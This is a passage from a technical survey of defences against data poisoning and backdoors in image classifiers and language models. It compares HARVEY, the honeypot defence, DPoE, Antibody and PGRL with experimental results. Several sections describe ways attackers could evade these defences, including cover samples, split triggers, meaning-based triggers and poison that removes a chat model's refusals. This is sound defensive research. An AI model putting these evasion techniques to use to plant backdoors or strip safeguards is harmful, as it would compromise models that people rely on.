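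Cross-entropy, RCE and SCE all fall as p rises, so for a given model they rank the samples in the same order. A defence like DBD, which keeps the half with the lowest loss, would select the same samples with any of them. The choice of loss matters when the loss also trains the model, or when the defence sorts by a fixed threshold. Cross-entropy has no upper limit and so no obvious threshold, while RCE has a natural one at its midpoint, p = 0.5.

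Zhao and Wressnegger replaced RCE in their own defence, HARVEY, with each of the other losses and used a threshold of 5.0. Averaged over four attacks, clean accuracy was 93.3% with RCE, 91.6% with SCE and 87.5% with cross-entropy. But a cross-entropy of 5.0 corresponds to p = 0.007, so the cross-entropy version treated as poisoned almost every sample that the model had begun to fit. The experiment therefore compares cut-offs as much as losses. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that a better threshold would improve the results, but choosing one would require knowing which samples are poisoned.

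### The four stages of HARVEY

HARVEY uses a deliberately backdoored model to find the poison.

1. **Initial split.** HARVEY trains a model normally for 20 passes and marks the half of the data with the lowest RCE as suspicious. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the model has learned the trigger early, the suspicious half is up to 20% poisoned.

2. **Learning the backdoor.** HARVEY discards this model and starts a new one, which it trains in rounds. In each round, the model first trains on the suspicious samples for ten passes. The sign of a sample's loss flips when its cross-entropy falls below 0.01, as in ABL but with a much lower threshold, to limit overfitting to the clean samples in the set. The model then spends one pass unlearning the samples that look clean, by raising the loss on those it still classifies correctly. HARVEY next splits the whole dataset again at the midpoint of the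 RCE range, and the lower half of the new suspicious set goes into the next round. It also adds samples where necessary to keep at least 1% of every class. In the example Zhao and Wressnegger plot, the split settles after about ten rounds.

3. **Recovering clean samples.** By this point the model is so biased towards the target label that it also fits most of the clean samples in the target class. In the example with the white square, the suspicious set would contain the 500 poisoned photographs and most of the 1,000 real trucks. Training on the rest would produce a model that hardly knows what a truck looks like. HARVEY therefore goes back to the model from the first round of stage 2, which can still tell the two groups apart. Suspicious samples with a high RCE under that model return to the clean set.

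4. **Final training.** HARVEY trains a new model with cross-entropy on the clean set for 100 passes and discards everything else.

Without the unlearning in the second stage, average clean accuracy over the same four attacks fell to 84.2%, because the suspicious set still contained many clean samples.

### HARVEY against four rivals

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with ABL, DBD and two other defences that need no clean reference data, D-ST and CBD. D-ST splits the data in fixed proportions, and CBD tries to suppress the backdoor during training. Five of the six main attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%. The sixth was a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Each table cell gives the average clean accuracy, then the highest ASR of any attack, both in percent.

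| Defence | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, larger network | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 / 100.0 | 93.7 / 100.0 | 57.0 / 100.0 |
| ABL | 82.8 / 10.3 | 88.5 / 55.8 | 47.2 / 100.0 |
| DBD | 69.3 / 100.0 | 91.5 / 100.0 | 51.4 / 100.0 |
| D-ST | 87.3 / 100.0 | 91.6 / 99.7 | 56.1 / 97.6 |
| CBD | 85.9 / 85.1 | 90.1 / 69.1 | 50.9 / 17.5 |
| HARVEY | 88.9 / 1.8 | 93.6 / 1.4 | 57.1 / 0.5 |

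HARVEY was the only defence tested that never failed badly against an attack. It was also fairly fast, taking 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training and 19 hours for DBD.

HARVEY sorts less precisely than these results suggest. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and the larger network, it caught all 5,000 poisoned images, but only 56% of the images it set aside were poisoned. It therefore discarded about 4,000 clean images, or 9% of the clean data. Accuracy fell by only half a point, presumably because CIFAR-10 has plenty of similar images. It might fall more on a dataset with few examples of some classes.

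A poisoning rate of 10% also favours HARVEY, because image classifiers learn a trigger faster when more samples carry it. At a much lower rate, the initial split may not put most of the poisoned samples in the suspicious half, and the model would then start by learning clean samples.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of the attacks in the main comparisons was designed to defeat the defence being tested. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about DeCE. They suggest, but did not test, that an attacker who did could add more poisoned samples so that the model learns the trigger earlier, at the risk that someone inspecting the data would notice. All their attacks change the output in the training data, so they did not test clean-label poisoning either.

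An attacker may not need more poisoned samples to get past DeCE. DeCE has the least effect on outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, so a subtle malicious change might work better than an obvious one. SABER makes such a change, although it was not designed specifically to defeat DeCE.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an attacker who adapts to it, but they report the experiment only in a supplement. Another of their papers, *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, warns that recent attacks use triggers closely entangled with the ordinary features of an image, which makes poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones. HARVEY needs the model to learn the trigger early, whereas DeCE needs it to learn the trigger late. An attacker who knows which defence is in use could therefore choose a trigger that the model learns too late for HARVEY or too early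 for DeCE.

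## Trust estimated with a second model

A noise-robust loss weights each sample by the model's own prediction, so a model that has partly learned a backdoor gives the poisoned samples more influence. A second model can provide a separate estimate of trust. The defender builds it to learn the backdoor but little of the task, then lowers the weight of the samples it fits easily. The defender then trains the main model on the reweighted data and discards the second model.

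### Origin in research on biased datasets

The idea comes from Nam and colleagues, whose GCE-trained network plays the part of the helper. In the main model's cross-entropy, the weight of a sample is

W = CE of the helper / (CE of the helper + CE of the main model)

If the helper gives the written label p = 0.99 and the main model gives it p = 0.5, their losses are 0.01 and 0.69, and the sample's weight is 0.014. If the helper instead gives the label p = 0.1, the weight rises to 0.77. Once both models fit a sample equally well, its weight returns to 0.5. This does little harm in a biased dataset, where the samples that follow the shortcut have correct labels, but a dirty-label poisoned sample has a false label, so its weight should stay near zero throughout training.

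Poisoned data also contains far fewer samples that follow the shortcut, perhaps 5% compared with at least 95% in the datasets of Nam and colleagues, so a helper with enough capacity would learn the task from the other samples. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* found that even 1% of samples conflicting with the shortcut kept a GCE-trained helper from fitting it fully, which made the weights less accurate. The paper proposes removing the samples that likely conflict with the shortcut from the helper's training data. A defender against backdoors would have to remove almost the whole dataset, so the helper needs some other restriction that keeps it from learning the task.

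### How the honeypot defence works

Tang and colleagues limit the information available to the helper. They first tested where a language model represents a trigger, using RoBERTa-base, which has twelve layers. They poisoned 5% of the sentences in SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, then froze the language model and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. On the lowest layers, the classifier fitted the poisoned sentences within a few hundred steps, but its loss on the clean ones stayed high. Lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, which is enough to recognise a nonsense word or biblical phrasing, but judging a review requires features of meaning that appear in higher layers.

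The helper, which Tang and colleagues call a honeypot, is therefore a single transformer layer with an output layer on top, and it reads only the output of RoBERTa's first layer. It trains alone for one pass through the data, using GCE with q = 0.5. The main model then starts training as well, and the defence computes a ratio for each sample x:

W(x) = CE of the honeypot on x / average CE of the main model over the last 100 steps

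If W(x) is above a cut-off of 0.1, the sample counts fully in the main model's cross-entropy. Otherwise it doesn't count at all.

The table shows how the ratio could develop for a poisoned and a clean sentence. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and both columns give the probability of the written label.

| Stage and sample | Honeypot's p | Main model's p | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up, poisoned | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
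| After warm-up, clean | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Later, poisoned | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Later, clean | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10 |

The poisoned sentence starts below the cut-off, so the main model doesn't train on it. As the main model learns the task from clean sentences, it gives the false label a lower probability, so its loss on the poisoned sentence rises and W falls further. Its loss on the clean sentence falls, which raises W for that sentence. The clean sentence's ratio is 25 times the poisoned sentence's at first, and about 1,500 times later. Tang and colleagues describe this process as positive feedback, and in their measurements the average ratio for clean samples kept rising after the warm-up.

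The feedback can also work against the defender if the main model learns the trigger before the honeypot does. The main model's loss on poisoned samples then drops, their ratio goes up, and they keep their full weight. This probably explains why the warm-up matters so much. On SST-2 with a word trigger, 200 warm-up steps left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, and 400 steps reduced it to 8.6%. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, 100 steps were too few but 200 were enough. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the honeypot has learned it, so a long warm-up is the safer choice.

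It is unclear whether the ratio's denominator is averaged for each sample or over all recent sentences. The feedback in the table requires a separate average for each sample, but 100 steps with 32 sentences each cover only 3,200 sentences, so few would appear in the window more than once. An average over all recent sentences would be the same for every sample, and the cut-off would become stricter as the main model improved. At an average main-model loss of 0.69, a sample would be dropped once the honeypot gave its label a probability above 0.93. At an average loss of 0.1, that probability would need to reach 0.99. The defence would then work only if the honeypot's confidence in the poisoned labels rose at least as fast as the main model improved on the task.

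### Results of the honeypot defence

The table compares the honeypot, the moderate-fitting method of Zhu and colleagues, and no defence, using RoBERTa-base on SST-2. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent. The honeypot figures are averages over three runs.

| Trigger | No defence | Moderate-fitting | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 94.6 / 100.0 | 92.5 / 16.4 | 93.7 / 6.6 |
| Sentence | 94.4 / 100.0 | 92.3 / 52.2 | 92.4 / 7.7 |
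| Biblical style | 93.9 / 100.0 | 92.2 / 60.5 | 93.2 / 20.9 |
| Grammatical structure | 94.5 / 100.0 | 92.9 / 59.1 | 93.3 / 22.9 |

The ASR of over 20% for the last two triggers probably comes mostly from bad paraphrases and not from a backdoor. Inserting a word leaves a negative review negative, but automatically paraphrasing it into another style or structure can make its meaning unclear, so even a model without a backdoor can give it the target label. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, a BERT-base classifier trained on clean data gave the target label to 25.2% of the SST-2 test sentences with a grammatical trigger. The honeypot's ASR on BERT-base was 29.0%.

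Tang and colleagues also tested three other language models and two other datasets. The ASR never exceeded 30.1%, and the highest values came from style and grammatical triggers on a dataset of offensive tweets. Clean accuracy on the tweets fell by up to 2.4 points with RoBERTa-base. The defence worked about equally well against word triggers at poisoning rates from 2.5% to 12.5%. It got worse against the style trigger as the poisoning rate rose. At 12.5%, the ASR was 28.7% and clean accuracy was 90.9%.

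A comparison with ABL, which isolates the samples with the lowest loss, supports attaching the honeypot to the lowest layer. On RoBERTa, ABL left the ASR between 67% and 91%. After one pass, only 2% to 6% of the samples it isolated were poisoned, about what random selection would give at the 5% poisoning rate Tang and colleagues normally used. After ten passes, the share was still below 16%. The full model learned the task before the trigger, as in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, while a classifier on its first layer learned the trigger first. As expected, the honeypot kept the ASR below 10% when attached to layers 0 to 3, but the ASR rose from layer 4 onwards.

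The defence also worked on a pretrained image classifier fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-10, with the honeypot attached after the first pooling layer. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.8% with a faint white square as the trigger and 10.8% with a black line, and clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Tang and colleagues did not test more elaborate image triggers.

It is harder to tell how much GCE contributes, because Tang and colleagues show only the honeypot's loss curves for different values of q, not the resulting ASR. Raising q helps the honeypot, but very high values made training unstable, so they settled on 0.5. A honeypot trained with ordinary cross-entropy might have protected the main model nearly as well, since the lowest layer already favours the trigger.

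Replacing the all-or-nothing rule with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, gave almost the same ASR, 6.8%. This is puzzling because an ordinary sigmoid of W − 0.1 would still give a sample with W near zero a weight of 0.48. Halving the influence of 5% poison should not be enough to stop a backdoor that succeeds with 2.5% poison. Either Tang and colleagues rescaled the sigmoid, or something other than the weights also contributes to the protection.

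### Attacks designed to evade the honeypot

Tang and colleagues tested three ways to make poisoned samples harder for the honeypot to learn, all with a sentence trigger. The first was a low poisoning rate, just high enough to give an ASR above 90% on an undefended model. The honeypot reduced the ASR to 7.6%. The second was to split the trigger, so that each training sample contained three random words of the sentence and test inputs contained the whole sentence. The ASR with the honeypot was then 10.2%. The third was to leave the correct labels on half of the triggered samples, which turns them into cover samples, and the ASR was 18.3%. When all three were combined, the ASR was 24.9% with the honeypot and 91.2% without it.

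Cover samples were the most effective of the three because they make the trigger a less reliable predictor of the target label. Suppose the attacker picks positive and negative reviews equally often, with "positive" as the target label. Three quarters of the triggered samples then have the target label, so the best prediction from the trigger alone gives that label a probability of 0.75. The resulting loss is 0.29, and its ratio to the loss of an untrained main model is about 0.4, well above the cut-off of 0.1. The defence mostly worked even though this calculation predicts that it should fail, so the honeypot must have used more than the trigger, perhaps by memorising individual reviews.

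None of these attacks targets the assumption that lower layers are enough to recognise the trigger. An attacker who knows the defence could use a trigger that depends on meaning, such as any mention of a betrayal in a review, however it is worded. The honeypot could then learn little from the first layer. The weaker results for style triggers fit this concern, although bad paraphrases may also explain them.

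### Denoised Product of Experts

The honeypot defence computes a weight and multiplies the loss by it. Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), the method of *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, gets a similar effect by combining the two models' predictions. The helper consists of the first few layers of the language model. If p is the main model's list of class probabilities and b is the helper's, training applies cross-entropy to

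p̂ = softmax(log p + β · log b)

where β sets how much the helper counts. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the combined prediction for a class is proportional to p · b^β. At test time the main model works alone.

The main model's log p equals its scores minus a constant, which cancels in the softmax. The gradient of the combined loss with respect to the main model's score for the written label therefore has size 1 − p̂, compared with 1 − p for ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives examples for two classes and β = 1.

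| Sample | Helper's b | Main model's p | Pull, CE | Pull, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, main model undecided | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Poisoned, main model rejects label | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Clean, helper undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean, easy for helper | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Clean, helper wrong | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the helper has learned the trigger, a poisoned sample has almost no pull on an undecided main model. The pull partly returns when the main model assigns a low probability to the false label, because the combined prediction is then less certain. Setting β = 2 would reduce this pull from 0.28 to 0.01, but also that of the easy clean sample from 0.10 to 0.01.

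The method relies on the smaller model, the helper, learning the trigger first, because nothing in the formula assigns the backdoor to it. Training updates both models through the same loss, and at β = 1 their roles are interchangeable. If the main model learns the trigger first, the combined prediction already matches the labels of poisoned samples, so the loss no longer trains the helper to recognise the trigger.

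### A noise-robust loss compared with reweighting

The "denoised" part of the name refers to an extra component that handles the false labels. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* tries four options for this component: symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), reweighting, R-Drop and label smoothing. Reweighting reduces the weight of samples that the helper predicts with high confidence. R-Drop runs each input through the main model twice with different parts randomly switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions. The rest of the system stays the same, so the experiment compares a noise-robust loss with an explicit trust weight.

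The model is BERT-base, and the tasks are SST-2, offensive tweets (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). The poisoning rate is 5% for word and sentence triggers and 20% for the grammatical trigger and the mixture of all three. The table gives the ASR in percent. "Plain" combines two models without any of the four options, and "clean data" is an ordinary model trained without poison.

| Task and trigger | Plain | With SCE | With reweighting | Clean data |
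|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 10.0 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| SST-2, sentence | 18.2 | 25.9 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| SST-2, grammatical | 29.1 | 30.5 | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| SST-2, mixed | 28.4 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| OffensEval, word | 12.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| OffensEval, sentence | 15.4 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| OffensEval, grammatical | 10.0 | 17.3 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| OffensEval, mixed | 6.4 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
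| AG News, word | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| AG News, sentence | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| AG News, grammatical | 12.7 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| AG News, mixed | 9.7 | 19.3 | 10.1 | 2.1 |

Reweighting has a lower ASR than SCE in ten of the twelve tests. The gap is largest for the grammatical trigger on SST-2, where clean accuracy is almost the same for all three versions (89.5% plain, 89.1% with SCE and 89.3% with reweighting). The gap is only three points for the word trigger on SST-2. On AG News, the two methods tie for the sentence trigger, and SCE has a slightly lower ASR for the grammatical trigger. The average ASR is 12.8% for the plain version and 14.7% with SCE. With reweighting it is 9.6%, close to the 9.3% of a model trained on clean data.

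So although adding SCE raised clean accuracy from 87.6% to 89.3%, as much as reweighting did, it made the defence slightly worse on average. A likely reason is that SCE reduces the influence of labels that contradict the prediction. Here the helper has learned the trigger, so the combined prediction matches the attacker's label, and SCE doesn't reduce that label's influence. Reweighting uses the same match as a sign of poisoning. This explanation assumes that SCE acts on the combined prediction, which the description of the method doesn't specify.

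R-Drop and label smoothing had lower average ASRs than reweighting, at 8.5% and 8.8%, but slightly lower clean accuracy. No option was consistently best. On unpoisoned data, all four versions were at most 0.3 points below ordinary training.

### Replication and later versions

The experiments on both defences mainly used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 with at most a few hundred million parameters. DPoE with R-Drop was also effective for classification with the larger Llama-2-7B. On SST-2, it reduced the ASR for the grammatical trigger from 95.2% to 19.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* leaves text generation to future work.

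Graf, Liu and Chen (2024) extended DPoE in *Two Heads are Better than One* and reimplemented the original for comparison. Two of them had worked on the original, and they used the same version with R-Drop, the same BERT model and the same poisoning rates. On SST-2, their results for word and sentence triggers were close to the original ones, but the ASR for the grammatical trigger was 90.6%, compared with 23.0% in the original paper. They don't explain this difference, which is much larger than the 16-point gap between SCE and reweighting for the same trigger. That gap could therefore partly depend on the settings or on chance.

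Choosing the settings is difficult because the defender has no labelled examples of poison, so DPoE builds a substitute from the training data. It treats samples as probably poisoned if the helper is confident about their label and the main model is not. It then prefers settings that give the main model low accuracy on these suspicious samples and high accuracy on probably clean ones. The low accuracy is partly a result of the selection, because a sample is only marked as suspicious if the main model is not confident about its label. Graf and colleagues point out that if the helper learns only one of several triggers, the suspicious set contains only that trigger, and the defence looks better than it is. They therefore also compare how many samples each setting flags. An unusually low number suggests that the helper has missed a trigger.

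Their own method, Nested Product of Experts, replaces the single helper with four, and a small gating network weights them for each input. Before the main training, each helper is trained to tell clean text from text with one type of trigger, which the defender inserts into a small clean dataset. The defender therefore needs some clean data and a guess at the types of trigger, but not the exact trigger. Against a mix of four trigger types, the ASR on SST-2 was 44.7%, compared with 53.7% for their DPoE. On TREC, a set of questions sorted into six categories, it was 10.8%, compared with 85.2%.

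Leaving out the practice stage raised the ASR from 4.2% to 99.8% for the grammatical trigger on TREC, but lowered it from 40.0% to 12.9% on SST-2. Graf and colleagues suggest that what a helper learns from the defender's trigger doesn't always carry over to the attacker's. They name the large number of settings as their method's main limitation. A defender who can't measure the true ASR would have trouble knowing, for example, whether to include the practice stage.

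### Antibody and the fine-tuning of chat models

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies trust weights to the fine-tuning of chat models. The setting is a company that fine-tunes its model on data submitted by customers. Some of the data pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer, and training on it can make the model stop refusing such requests. There is no trigger, so this isn't backdoor poisoning. Instead of the ASR, Nguyen and colleagues measure a harmful score, the share of answers to 699 malicious prompts that a moderation model flags.

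Antibody needs no helper, because it compares two answers from the same model. For each request x with the customer's answer y, it computes

r = log( probability of y given x / probability of a generic refusal given x )

The refusal is a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request", drawn from a set of 100. A model that has learned to refuse should find the refusal more likely than a harmful answer, which makes r low. The weights come from a softmax over the batch:

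w_i = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

With τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a harmless sample with r = 3 gets 148 times the weight of a harmful one with r = −2. Antibody recomputes the weights at every step.

Under this formula, two harmless samples with scores of 1 and 6 also differ in weight by a factor of 148, so the customer's most typical examples may dominate a batch while unusual ones have little influence. The numerator is larger for answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, much like the factor p in MAE, so a harmful answer gains weight if the model starts to learn it. Because the weights in a batch add up to 1, they only shift influence from one sample to another. If a customer sent only harmful data, the model would still train on it at full strength. Nguyen and colleagues assume a mixture of harmful and harmless data and test harmful shares of up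 to 25%.

Before any customer data arrives, the company makes two changes to its own safety training to support the weights. The first makes the loss on harmful samples nearly flat around the model's current parameters, which keeps their gradients small at the start of fine-tuning. The second simulates a step of harmful training and teaches the model to refuse even after that step, so that the weights stay reliable if some harmful data gets through. The table shows results from adding the components one at a time for Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, of which 20% are harmful and the rest come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

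| Training | Harmful score (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| + flat loss on harmful samples | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| + weights during fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| + refusal after a simulated attack | 1.2 | 15.1 |

The weights cut the harmful score by about two thirds, but accuracy on the customer's task fell by 2.2 points. The last component recovered more than half of that drop. The full method still beats ordinary fine-tuning, because the flat-loss training helps the task more than the weights hurt it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the weights on a model with ordinary safety training, so the table doesn't show how well they would work alone.

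With no harmful samples, accuracy was 15.8% with Antibody, 12.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 16.5% with Booster, an earlier defence that uses similar safety training but does not weight the training samples. With 20% harmful data, Antibody trailed Booster by one to two points on the newer Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B models. On sentiment and news classification with Llama-2-7B, Antibody was slightly more accurate than both Booster and ordinary fine-tuning.

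It did worst on open-ended instructions. Its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. A judge preferred its answers to a reference 58.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 65.2% for Booster. This test used one run and 105 instructions, so the difference in preference from ordinary fine-tuning is three or four answers. Training also made 100 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the other tasks, which gives the model more time to learn the harmful samples.

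The defence also requires extra computation from the company. Scoring the refusals raises the time for each fine-tuning job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, and the one-off safety training takes 5.8 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened sharply at ten times the usual learning rate.

Antibody's weights would probably do little against an ordinary backdoor. If an attacker adds a nonsense word to a film review and changes the label to "positive", the request is harmless, so a refusal is unlikely with or without the trigger. The score then depends mostly on the probability the model assigns to the written answer, which a noise-robust loss also uses.

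## Trust measured against data known to be clean

The honeypot defence and DPoE estimate trust with helper models trained on the poisoned data, so their trust weights are wrong whenever the helper learns something other than the trigger. A defender who has verified even a hundred samples by hand has a reference that the attacker did not write. Several methods weight the training data by comparing its gradients, features or loss histories with those of verified samples.

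### Learning to reweight

A high loss may mean that a sample's label is wrong or that the sample comes from a rare class. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argue that telling these cases apart requires a small clean dataset. Their method gives weight to a training sample if a gradient step on it would lower the loss on the clean set.

Each step uses a batch of training samples and a batch of clean ones. Suppose every training sample starts with a weight ε_i of zero, and consider the trial step

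θ̂ = θ − α Σ ε_i ∇f_i

where f_i is the loss of sample i and α is the step size. Let G be the average loss on the clean batch. Raising ε_i slightly moves the parameters in the direction −∇f_i, so G changes at the rate

∂G/∂ε_i = −α ∇G · ∇f_i

A positive dot product means that the sample's gradient agrees with the clean gradient, and a step on the sample then lowers the clean loss. The method replaces negative dot products with zero and scales the rest to add up to 1:

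w_i = max(0, ∇G · ∇f_i) / Σ_j max(0, ∇G · ∇f_j)

If three samples have dot products of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The model's actual update then uses the weighted training samples. The clean set only determines the weights, which avoids the overfitting that training on so few samples would cause.

Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because training a model to increase a loss is often unstable. Their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They tested it on wrong labels and unbalanced classes, but not on backdoors.

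### Why a clean set can miss a backdoor

The clean set contains no triggers, so its loss hardly depends on how the model responds to one. In Manoj and Blum's linear example, adding the trigger direction to the model's weights leaves the score of every clean input unchanged. The gradient of the clean loss therefore has no component in that direction, and training the model to associate a white square with "truck" does not affect a sample's weight.

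A dirty-label sample can still lose weight because of its other content. A dog labelled "truck" also pushes ordinary dog features towards "truck", which conflicts with the clean dogs. The last layer of a classifier with only these two classes shows when this works. Suppose the clean set has equal numbers of dogs and trucks and the model fits them equally well. Before the cut-off at zero, the weight of a photograph labelled "truck" is then proportional to

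(1 − p) · (similarity to clean trucks − similarity to clean dogs)

where p is the label probability and similarity is the average dot product between the photograph's features and those of the clean ones. While the network represents the dog with the square as a dog, the bracket is negative and the photograph has no influence. If the square comes to dominate the features, the photograph resembles a truck, the bracket turns positive, and training on it strengthens the backdoor.

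In a clean-label attack, the photograph really does show a truck, so it gets a positive weight from the start. Distorting it to make it harder to recognise lowers p, which can increase the weight. This calculation covers only one layer, but it suggests that the method detects false labels but not triggers.

Experiments on repairing models also show that clean data has only a weak effect on a backdoor. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier with 2,000 poisoned images, then fine-tuned the classifier on clean images. Removing the backdoor completely took about 512,000 clean images, or 40% of the clean dataset. Fine-tuning a trained model is a different task from weighting samples during training, but both rely on the gradient from clean data.

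### Prototype-Guided Robust Learning

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compare features instead of gradients. Their method, PGRL, needs ten clean samples per class, which is 100 images for CIFAR-10. The model trains on these alone for five passes and then on the poisoned dataset for another 50. Each training sample that passes a label check gets a weight between −1 and 1.

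For the label check, the network turns every image into a vector of 128 numbers with length 1. The prototype of a class is the average vector of its ten clean images. PGRL gives each training sample the provisional label of the most similar prototype, and the model trains on the sample only if this matches the written label. The dog labelled "truck" therefore passes only if the network places it closest to the truck prototype. PGRL repeats the check each time the sample comes up in training, so a rejected sample can be accepted later.

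A barely trained network may place all images near the same prototype, in which case only one class would pass. PGRL therefore uses optimal transport to assign a batch's provisional labels jointly, favouring similar prototypes but spreading the batch roughly evenly over the classes. Adding this step raised clean accuracy from 16% to 92% and lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 1%.

The weight depends on the distance d between a sample's features and those of the nearest clean sample with the same label. PGRL first compresses the features from 2,048 numbers to ten, because distances are less informative in very high dimensions. It then computes a closeness q, proportional to exp(−d²/2), and sets

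w = 1 if q > τ

w = 2(q − q_min)/(τ − q_min) − 1 otherwise

where q_min is the lowest closeness in the dataset. The threshold τ is chosen to give 90% of the samples a weight of 1. Beyond it, the weight drops quickly. If q_min is close to zero, w reaches 0 when d² is 1.4 above its value at the threshold, and −0.9 when it is 6 above. PGRL recalculates the weights every five passes and averages them with the previous ones.

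Because the share is fixed, 10% of the samples get less than full weight even if none are poisoned, which is a source of clean defence bias. If more than 10% are poisoned, some poisoned samples must get full weight, and only the label check can stop them.

### Why negative weights unlearn

If the trust weight w is negative, the sample's pull, w(1 − p), lowers the label's probability p instead of raising it. With w = −0.8, the pull is −0.08 at p = 0.9 and −0.4 at p = 0.5, so unlearning speeds up as p falls. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this could continue indefinitely, which is the kind of instability that Ren and colleagues wanted to avoid. PGRL sets the loss of a negatively weighted sample to zero once the model stops predicting its label.

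A negative weight makes the model unlearn a sample, as in ABL, whereas a weight of zero would only stop the model from learning from it. Unlearning also weakens what the model learned from poisoned samples that received positive weights. However, giving a clean sample a negative weight actively harms the model.

### Low poisoning rates and cover samples

Guo and colleagues compared PGRL with eight other defences on CIFAR-10, using three attacks. Pattern pastes a small pattern into a corner of the image and changes the label. AdapBlend also changes labels, but it adds cover samples and uses a different version of the trigger at test time. Freq is a clean-label attack that adds a high-frequency disturbance to the image. Each attack poisoned 5% or 0.3% of the training images (2,500 or 150).

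The table shows the percentage of poisoned samples each method caught, first at 5% and then at 0.3%. The last column gives the range of clean samples wrongly flagged across the six tests.

| Method | Sign of poisoning | Pattern | AdapBlend | Freq | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Low loss early in training | 95 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 93 / 1 | 1–5 |
| ASD | Low loss, with a clean set as a guide | 100 / 12 | 39 / 33 | 91 / 62 | 47–51 |
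| DBD | High loss after training features without labels | 99 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 30 / 64 | 47–51 |
| EBD | Features that change when the image is altered | 100 / 100 | 29 / 21 | 30 / 91 | 7–80 |
| Confusion training | Label survives training on wrong labels | 100 / 100 | 91 / 64 | 100 / 73 | 23–69 |
| VaB | Early learning | 100 / 65 | 5 / 8 | 100 / 100 | 19–48 |
| PGRL, label check only | Far from the label's prototype | 1 / 5 | 98 / 95 | 0 / 0 | 1–2 |
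| PGRL, weights only | Far from clean samples | 98 / 99 | 99 / 7 | 91 / 97 | 1–2 |
| PGRL | Both | 99 / 100 | 96 / 86 | 93 / 93 | 2–3 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which treats the samples with the lowest early loss as poisoned, caught 95% of the Pattern samples at the higher rate but 2% at the lower one. It caught none when the attack used cover samples. ABL always isolated 5% of the data in these tests, so random selection would have caught about 5% of the poison. ABL did worse than chance in the last two cases because the model fitted many clean images before the poisoned ones.

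Attacks lose little effectiveness at a low poisoning rate. With no defence, the Pattern attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% with 150 poisoned images, and Li and colleagues, who developed ABL, noted that several strong attacks succeed with only 50 or 100.

Cover samples slow learning by contradicting the poisoned ones. A dog image with the trigger and the label "truck" trains the model to associate the trigger with trucks, but a ship image with the trigger and the label "ship" trains it to ignore the trigger. Cover samples also spread triggered images over many classes, so the poisoned ones no longer form a clear group in feature space. This weakens the attack too. Without a defence, AdapBlend had an ASR of 82% at the higher rate and 51% at the lower.

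The delay helps PGRL's label check, which rejects a mislabelled, poisoned image of a dog only while the model still recognises it as a dog. The check cannot detect clean-label attacks, because their poisoned images are correctly labelled.

The weights fail in the opposite case, AdapBlend at 0.3%, because they work only when the poisoned samples lie far from the clean ones. Used alone, they left an ASR above 82%, compared with 51% for the undefended model. This may be because they suppressed the cover samples and kept the poisoned ones, making the trigger a more reliable predictor. With both components, the ASR stayed below 2% and clean accuracy above 91% in all six tests.

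PGRL wrongly flags 3% of clean samples, which at a poisoning rate of 0.3% means about 1,500 clean images flagged when only 150 are poisoned. The comparison also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Confusion training worked against all three attacks with 2,000 clean images, but with 100, the number PGRL uses, clean accuracy was below 88% in every test.

PGRL also kept the ASR at 2% or less against four other attacks, one of them on speech recordings. On an ImageNet dataset of 540,000 images, it reduced the ASR from 97% to 1% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. With only one clean image per class on CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 1%, but PGRL flagged 7% of the clean samples and accuracy fell to 87%.

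### An attacker who knows PGRL

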